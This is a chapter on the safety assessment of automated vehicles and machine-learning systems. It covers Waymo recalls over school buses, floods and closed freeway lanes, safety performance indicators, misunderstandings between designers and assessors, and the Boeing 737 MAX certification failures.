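In the case behind the first recall, two Waymo cars hit the same towed truck within minutes of each other. Human drivers do not all make the same mistake, but every car in a fleet running the same software is likely to repeat an error whenever the situation recurs, until somebody changes the software or keeps the cars away from that situation.

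The flood recall started with restrictions instead of a repair. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that a car on a faster road may slow for a flooded lane but not stop. By 20 April, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. NHTSA acknowledged the recall and reminded Waymo that the agency still needed a description of the final remedy. Narrowing the operational design domain protects people immediately, but it assumes that the company can tell in time where the water is.

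### School buses: one hazard, two causes

American drivers must stop when a school bus shows flashing red lights and extends its stop arm. Waymo's cars also had a rule to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software release of 20 August 2025 introduced a conflict between the two rules by changing how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that release, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on.

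Nobody had changed the rule about holding up buses, so an engineer checking only the changed parts would have had little reason to test it. The timing may also have contributed, because a late August release follows the school holidays, and recent test drives would have encountered few school buses.

Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers investigated a rising number of cases in October, and a committee approved an urgent fix on 30 October. The whole fleet had the fix by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with the fault.

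Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes from the start of the school year. They asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. Waymo declined, saying its new software did better than human drivers around school buses (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). According to School Bus Fleet, Austin's school district objected that five of the violations had happened after Waymo's 5 November letter saying that updates were in place. Some of those cars may not yet have had the update, which didn't reach all cars until 17 November.

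That explanation does not fit the incident of 12 January 2026. According to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus in Austin. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five human drivers passed the same bus. Talk1370 reports a further case on 25 March.

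Koopman concludes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully address the issue. The hazard did remain, but the fault from August may well be gone, because in January the software stopped the vehicle and requested input from a person, who gave the wrong answer. The recall dealt with one cause, and the same dangerous behaviour then occurred through another. The shuttle's designers found the same problem in their analysis, where the low scanner led to more remote releases, some of them mistaken. A company that closes a hazard log entry as soon as it corrects the first cause will miss the second.

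### Closed freeway lanes: the fault that returned

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events that preceded the construction-zone recall. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

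Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It then updated the software to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards, and slow down when the car might be in one. It began to resume freeway trips on 25 June.

In autumn, Waymo's cars again drove into closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or an injury. California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. It announced two recalls on 20 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). By then Waymo had fixed its cars' problem with police hand signals, but it was still working on closed lanes at the end of the month.

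So a similar fault returned after a fix, but the counts don't show how well the fix worked. There were 13 events in 38 days in spring and 11 in 40 days in autumn. If Waymo's cars met 2,000 closures in the first period and 10,000 in the second (invented figures), the error rate fell from about 1 in 150 to 1 in 900. If they met the same number in both, the rate hardly changed. The recall reports don't give the number of closures the cars met, which designers need to decide whether to refine the remedy or look for a different one.

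California acted on the incidents without waiting for an incident rate. That was reasonable, because road workers may be standing behind the cones and the whole fleet runs the same software. Waymo's low overall crash rate is weak evidence that those workers are safe, since closed lanes make up a tiny part of the driving it covers.

### Useful rules in the wrong situation

Several of these failures have the same structure. The software followed a rule that the designers had added for a good reason, in a situation where another rule should have taken priority:

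| Company | Rule | Reason for it | What should have taken priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Wait a second before braking hard | False alarms | Braking for a person in the road |
| Cruise | Pull over after a side collision | Blocked traffic | Staying still with a person under the car |
| Waymo | Do not hold up a bus | Delays to public transport | Staying stopped for a school bus |
| Waymo | Avoid other hazards on the freeway | Collisions | Staying out of closed lanes |

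Analysts can search for such conflicts before launch by pairing each rule that makes the vehicle move with each rule that makes it stop, then asking which one takes priority and whether it should. With 20 rules of each kind, there are 400 pairs, which one engineer could check in less than two weeks at ten minutes a pair. The search won't find a conflict that depends on a misclassification, as Cruise's did, unless the analysts also ask what happens when the software is wrong about the situation.

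### Turning service data into design changes

Regulators' reporting schemes concentrate on crashes. None of the closed-lane events in autumn or the known school-bus cases was a crash, so a developer that studied only crash reports would have missed them. Waymo found its first school-bus case through field monitoring, and Austin's buses carried their own cameras. A developer therefore has to decide in advance which harmless events to record, such as entering a closed lane, moving off while a school bus's stop arm is out, or needing a person's help.

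Recording events is only half of the job, because somebody also has to know when there are too many. A *safety performance indicator* is a measurement with a threshold, chosen so that crossing the threshold casts doubt on a particular claim in the safety case. UL 4600 expects developers to use such indicators. For the shuttle, with 200 vehicles in service and invented numbers, some of them might be:

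| Assumption in the safety case | What the company counts | Expected | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote staff make a mistake in at most 1 of 200 releases | Mistaken releases, found by a second person who reviews the video | 30 a month | 40 a month | Two people confirm every release |
| At most 1 in 2,000 encounters is unfamiliar | Unfamiliar encounters on the hospital route | 15 a month | 22 a month | Slow down there and study the recordings |
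| Each shuttle can brake at 3 metres per second squared | Failures in a daily brake test | None | 1 | That shuttle stays in the depot |
| Shuttles stay out of closed streets | Entries into closed streets | None | 1 | All shuttles avoid roadworks until engineers find the cause |

The first threshold allows for chance variation. If staff make a mistake in 1 of 200 releases on average, the count will still reach 40 in about 5% of months. If they make twice as many mistakes, it will almost certainly reach 40 in the first month. A company with 20 such indicators should therefore expect about one false alarm a month, and staff who have investigated a dozen false alarms may stop taking new alarms seriously.

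An alarm helps only if someone has the authority to act on it. At Waymo, a Field Safety Committee can restrict driving or approve an urgent software change, and a Safety Board decides on recalls. The committee met the day after the events of 18 May and restricted freeway driving. The board first discussed the events two weeks later, asked for more information, and decided on a recall on 8 June. This division of authority seems sensible because a restriction is easy to reverse and the committee can impose one before anyone understands the cause.

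Uber's 18 phone violations could also have served as an indicator. The safety of its tests depended on operators watching the road, and the company had cameras that could measure whether they did. But it had no written claim that they would, no threshold, and no one whose job was to compare the measurements with it.

Indicators can miss hazards that nobody anticipated, because each one tests an assumption that somebody wrote down. If Cruise's safety engineers never considered that a person might be under the car, they had no reason to count anything that would have revealed the danger. To find such hazards, a company depends on investigating odd events one by one, including those in which nobody was harmed.

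### Do lessons pass between companies?

Other developers can't copy Waymo's fix for school buses because their software works differently, but they can recreate the situation. The description "a car waits for a school bus while its software predicts that the bus will pull out" is enough to build a simulation and reveals no trade secrets. The same is true of descriptions of a truck towed at an odd angle or a person trapped under the vehicle. Companies could share these descriptions through European scenario databases such as those in SUNRISE and SYNERGIES.

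Public recall reports already describe many of these situations, but they arrive late. Waymo's first known school-bus case was on 22 September 2025, and the recall report is dated 10 December. If a competitor's vehicles had the same weakness, they would have kept driving past school buses for eleven weeks before the competitor could read about the problem in the report.

Knowing about a hazard is also much easier than removing it. Two years before Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes, Koopman and Widen had described a robotaxi stuck in wet concrete in a construction zone. Waymo would have known that roadworks are dangerous without that example. Knowing which remedies others had tried and how often they failed might have helped, but companies publish very little of that information.

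Voluntary disclosure has a poor record. The NTSB notes that 16 developers had sent NHTSA a safety self-assessment by the time of the Tempe report in late 2019, while 62 had permits to test in California. The assessments varied greatly in topics and detail, and NHTSA did not publish an evaluation of them. Uber submitted its assessment about seven months after the Tempe crash.

Companies have understandable reasons not to share safety information. A log that helps a competitor's engineers may also help a lawyer suing for damages, and a frank account of a near miss may lead a regulator to restrict the company's permit. A company that has paid for millions of miles of driving is also reluctant to give away what it learned from them. US law partly reduces the legal risk by barring the use of NTSB accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but this protection does not cover what a company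 publishes itself.

The most useful accounts of failure have come from companies in serious trouble. Uber gave investigators a full set of data after a death, and Cruise (2024) released the law firm's review in a filing with California's utilities commission after losing its permit. Both businesses have since closed or been sold, so their lessons are mainly useful to other companies. Cruise's experience also gives companies a reason to be open with regulators, but a limited one, since regulators can punish only the omissions they discover.

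## Where do designers and assessors misunderstand each other?

Uber's trainers used dummies to simulate pedestrians stepping into the road in front of operators, while the developers of its prediction software had assumed that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks. Each group knew something the other needed. Researchers have surveyed and interviewed safety engineers and machine learning developers about such gaps. The samples are small, but the same few misunderstandings recur.

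### How safety practitioners see their tools and their standing

Gleirscher and Nyokabi (2018), in *Safety Practice and its Practitioners*, surveyed 124 people who work on the safety of cars, aircraft, factories and other systems. The respondents answered online between July and September 2017. One question was whether the available standards and methods are adequate for ensuring safety in particular applications:

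| Application | Respondents with an opinion | "Not adequate" or only "slightly adequate" |
|---|---|---|
| Applications based on AI or machine learning | 79 | 90% |
| Highly automated and autonomous driving | 79 | 80% |
| Drones | 67 | 73% |
| Highly automated air traffic control | 72 | 50% |

Of 102 respondents, 48 agreed and 31 disagreed that FMEA, fault trees and similar techniques had become too difficult to apply to complex new technology. These answers mainly show how things stood in 2017, before ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 filled some of the gaps.

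Of 95 respondents, 62 rated the value of their own role as high or very high, but only 35 believed that colleagues outside safety valued it as highly. The second figure is the respondents' guess, since those colleagues were not surveyed. Some respondents blamed timing. One complained that "we are the last to get the inputs", and another said that late involvement makes safety work more expensive and reduces it to a formality. Colleagues may well resent an objection raised just before a launch, even if the safety engineer could not have raised it earlier.

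Safety practitioners can also find it hard to justify their requirements. Their most valued source of knowledge is experience from earlier safety projects, which 89 of 97 respondents rated high or very high. But a designer who asks why the shuttle needs a second scanner can't check that experience. Accidents are more persuasive, and 70 of 96 respondents agreed that they help in arguing for safety, but a new machine has no accidents to cite.

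### One word with two meanings

"Validation" is an especially confusing word. To an assessor, it means checking that the system is safe and fit for its use, but machine learning developers use a "validation set" of pictures to compare versions of a model while they are still building it.

Suppose the shuttle's developers try 50 versions of the pedestrian detector on 2,000 pictures and keep the best one. They then report that they validated the detector on those pictures and it missed 11. (As before, the shuttle's numbers are invented.) An assessor who doesn't know about the other versions could take this as evidence that the detector is good enough for the hospital route. If every version really misses 1% of pictures, each will miss 20 on average, but the version with the fewest misses will miss only about 11 by chance, assuming their errors are unrelated. The real miss rate is then almost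 twice the reported one.

"Safe" also has more than one meaning. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers. One interviewee described a safe vehicle as robust, resilient and working "as intended". Another explained that ISO 21448 deals with intended functions that behave hazardously in adverse situations. By the first description, the shuttle is safe in fog as long as its camera works as built, but an assessor who follows ISO 21448 would want to know whether the shuttle can still stop for a pedestrian.

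Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 people at six companies who deal with the social and ethical risks of machine learning. A product manager observed that sociologists think in terms of harm and engineers in terms of failure. When assessing the shuttle, a team that looks only for failures will miss a blocked ambulance entrance, which does harm although nothing has failed. A team that looks only for harms will miss a jammed door, since that failure does little harm.

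The interviewers introduced FMEA and STPA in about five minutes each, using a car tyre and a surgical technique as examples. The participants then described how they would apply the methods to a machine learning system. They liked the structure of both, but one manager called the methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at". These are first impressions from people without safety training, only two of whom were engineers, so they show how newcomers see the methods, not how well the methods work.

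In FMEA, a high detection score normally means that a failure is hard to detect. Rismani and colleagues describe the scale the other way round, with 10 for the failures most likely to be detected, but still treat a higher risk priority number as a higher risk. On the usual scale, adding a self-check for dirt on the shuttle's lens lowers the number from 378 to 108, but on the reversed scale it would raise the number from 216 to 486 and make the shuttle appear more dangerous. A designer and an assessor who use different scales can therefore disagree about every row of the analysis even if their arithmetic is correct.

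### The average and the worst case

A machine learning engineer told Saeeda and Abraham that if a new version does worse at something, this has to be "justified by an improvement somewhere else that may be more important". A solution architect in the same study described working out the accuracy in every scenario and then using the worst. The two rules can lead to opposite decisions about the same software:

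| Pedestrians missed | Old detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| Of 20,000 wheelchair users | 1 | 10 |
| Of 980,000 other pedestrians | 45 | 20 |
| Total per million | 46 | 30 |

The new detector misses a third fewer people overall, so the engineer could justify releasing it. But it misses 1 wheelchair user in 2,000, which is ten times the old detector's rate and ten times the shuttle's limit of 1 in 20,000. Wheelchair users are also less able to jump aside.

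Both calculations are correct, so designers and assessors can settle the matter by estimating the harm from waiting. In six weeks, a fleet of 200 shuttles has about 168,000 encounters with a pedestrian in its path. Keeping the old detector for that time means about three more missed pedestrians. Since 49 in 50 missed pedestrians get clear, that is about 0.05 collisions. This risk is small enough for the developers to fix the problem with wheelchair users before replacing the old detector. With a much larger fleet or a much bigger improvement, the delay could hurt more people than the new weakness would, and the designers and assessors would then have to weigh one group's risk against another's.

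### New versions and old evidence

Saeeda and Abraham use "requirements debt" to mean incomplete, ambiguous or outdated requirements that someone will have to fix later. They describe how new software, sensors and national rules arrive faster than teams update their documents and repeat their tests. The written requirements then gradually stop matching what the system does.

A new camera can make an earlier test result unreliable even if the software stays the same. Suppose the shuttle's supplier switches to a camera with the same number of pixels but twice the field of view. The designers welcome the change because the new camera also covers the kerbs. But a person 12 metres away now looks roughly as small as a person 24 metres away did before, and all the training pictures come from the old camera. The requirement still specifies detection from 12 metres, and the file still contains a report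 that the shuttle passed. An assessor can notice the problem only if the report identifies the camera.

The study shows how such debt could build up, but it does not measure how much of it the companies have or whether it has made any vehicle less safe. Some of the evidence is thin. For example, the only quotation supporting the claim that new kinds of computer make old verification results obsolete is a remark about moving "from binaries into quantum". Saeeda and Abraham also regard the debt as a by-product of innovation rather than a failure of management, which is too generous to managers, who decide how often to release software and how many people check it.

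### Assumptions that one side never writes down

Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed eight practitioners and two academic researchers for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023). A runtime monitor checks a model's behaviour while the system is in use. Four interviewees reported a lack of guidelines for choosing training data, and the choice may follow habits that nobody has properly documented. Six said requirements for the variety or completeness of the data were missing. One interviewee asked "What does that mean?" about a team's agreement to collect data "under varying weather conditions".

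For the shuttle, 9,900 pictures in sunshine and 100 in drizzle would satisfy such a requirement. If the detector found the pedestrian in all 100 drizzle pictures, the rule of three would support only a miss rate below 3% in drizzle. A usable requirement has to list the kinds of weather and the number of different pedestrians needed in each. Writing it forces the designers and assessors to discuss, before anyone takes pictures, how much evidence they need.

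The standards can add to the confusion. One engineer pointed out that ISO 26262 gives acceptable failure rates for hardware but prescribes only a process for software. A model developer may therefore bring an accuracy figure when the assessor expects process records. Five interviewees found that the safety standards their companies use give no suitable guidance for machine learning.

Sometimes the designers do not know the assumptions either. A test engineer explained that his team could see only a model's inputs and outputs, because "we have a supplier and they don't want to tell us". Teams often add a monitor in such cases, but another interviewee objected that this moves responsibility for safety from the model to the monitor, when both should share it. A monitor can also reject correct detections, as the filter in the SMIRK braking system did.

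Similar problems occur in machine learning outside safety-critical work. *On the Interaction between Software Engineers and Data Scientists* cites a study in which Lewis and colleagues interviewed data scientists, software engineers and operations staff, and found that incorrect assumptions about the model caused most of the mismatches.

*On the Interaction between Software Engineers and Data Scientists* (2024) notes that software teams at Microsoft consistently named collaboration as a challenge. *Exploring CoCo Challenges in ML Engineering Teams* (2026) summarises 45 interviews at 28 organisations, which found problems with communication, documentation, engineering and process. A researcher in the study by Rismani and colleagues said it is very difficult to get people to write down a model of an entire machine learning system. Analysts using STPA need such a model by the second step, when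 they draw the control structure.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best documented case of a safety assessment that did not keep up with a design change. The change involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), an automated function in a piloted airliner, not an autonomous system. MCAS automatically adjusted the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air.

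Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed windup turns, which are tightening turns that airliners rarely make with passengers on board. It later modified the software to keep the nose from rising too easily at low speed. Because the tail has less effect at low speed, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move it per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, describes this as a change from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one.

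A mistaken activation was now more powerful and could happen soon after take-off, when pilots have little height in which to recover. MCAS also relied on a single sensor and could reset and repeat its command, both of which the FAA (2021) lists as safety issues. Two aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, and 346 people died.

The official reviews found that information had failed to reach the people who needed it:

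- Boeing did not adequately brief regulators about the system, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019).
- The FAA assigned too few specialists, and they did not know enough about MCAS (Insurance Journal (2019)).
- Nobody evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function during certification (AVweb's *Review Panel*).
- The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, as the Department of Transportation OIG, the department's inspector general, reported in 2021.

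In its covering letter, the Joint Authorities Technical Review only raises the question of whether poor communication was one reason the dangers of the change went unaddressed.

According to the Department of Transportation's inspector general, Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Under the rule for changed aircraft, a manufacturer has to reassess only the parts it changes and the parts those changes affect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that this works for separate changes but does not adequately address their combined effects. The rule also depends on someone recognising what a change affects. In June 2026, the inspector general's recommendation to update the rule was still open.

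### What the remedies cost

A remedy that takes little work is to link each assumption in the safety analysis to the design value it depends on. If the analysis of MCAS assumes a movement of at most 0.6 degrees, an analyst should receive a warning when anyone enters 2.5 in the software. The shuttle's designers might link 40 values, including the braking rate, the camera model and the delay in the remote operator's video. If five of them change in each six-week release and each takes two hours to review, the work comes to ten hours per release. The purchasing department has to use the same system, or it will still be able to change the brake pads without an analyst noticing. The links also don't cover assumptions that nobody has recognised.

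Saeeda and Abraham suggest keeping a register of overdue tests and outdated requirements. This takes little work to set up, but it helps only if a long list can delay a release.

Information from suppliers is harder to get. A carmaker can demand details of the training data in its contract, but the supplier may raise the price or refuse. A compromise is to ask for test results broken down by weather, lighting and type of pedestrian, which reveal much less about how the model works.

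Thieme and colleagues report that the 30 participants in the 2022 workshop in Dublin recommended that teams assessing risk have a shared understanding and language. The participants considered computer scientists alone insufficient and suggested that regulators could specify which other disciplines must take part. People can approve a glossary and go on using words as they always have, so it would probably be more effective for developers and assessors to spend an afternoon on one real test report, with each side explaining what it takes "validated on 2,000 pictures" to mean.

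The workshop also urged developers to involve risk specialists early in the design, which means the specialists analyse some designs that the company later drops. If the shuttle's designers consider three designs and an analyst spends 15 days on each, 30 of the 45 days go to designs that nobody builds. At €1,000 a day, those 30 days cost €30,000. Refitting 200 shuttles at €5,000 each would cost €1 million, so the early work pays for itself if it has more than a 3% chance of preventing such a refit.

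### Joining early or staying impartial

Deciding whether to join a project early is harder for approval authorities than for a company's own specialists. Britain's railway regulators and the Norwegian Maritime Authority join early, while some other authorities stay out to remain impartial.

The main danger of joining designers and assessors is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the company it is supposed to control. The 737 MAX is evidence of this danger. The FAA had delegated part of the certification work to Boeing employees, and reviewers found "undue pressures" on them, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). The inspector general concluded that the arrangement did not make these employees independent enough. Even after the crashes, Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots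 react to an MCAS failure, according to a Senate Commerce Committee investigation.

The Boeing case only partly supports keeping assessors at a distance from designers, because delegation gave Boeing influence over the assessment without giving the FAA's own specialists a good understanding of MCAS. In Norway, the authority's own staff take part in the projects, so the authority keeps what they learn. Officials who suggested a solution may still be reluctant to reject it later.

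An authority can reduce this risk by sending one official to the design meetings and having another, who did not attend, make the decision. The first official should ask questions, such as what the shuttle does when its camera loses sight of a person, and leave the choice of a radar or a scanner to the designers. The second official then has to learn the system from the documents, which also tests whether they are complete. This could add several weeks of work, and a small authority may not have two people who understand neural networks.

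Evidence that joint work makes systems safer is mostly opinion. In the 2017 survey by Gleirscher and Nyokabi, 73 of 94 respondents agreed that a lack of collaboration between safety and security engineers is hazardous, and 60 agreed that the two groups rarely interact when a project sets its requirements. The outside verifiers' work with the developers of ACAS X is more concrete evidence, but it is hard to separate the effect of that work from the effect of the developers' own tests. A developer can also do harm by keeping its distance, as Cruise did with its "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

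Early contact between designers and assessors would probably be most useful for agreeing on what counts as safe enough, since none of the testers interviewed at nine companies in 2026 had a generally effective way to define it. An authority can set the measure and the pass mark before it sees a design. A pass mark for missed pedestrians, for example, does not favour radar over laser scanners. Companies will still lobby for an easy pass mark, so the authority should publish the mark and the reasons for it before the first application arrives.
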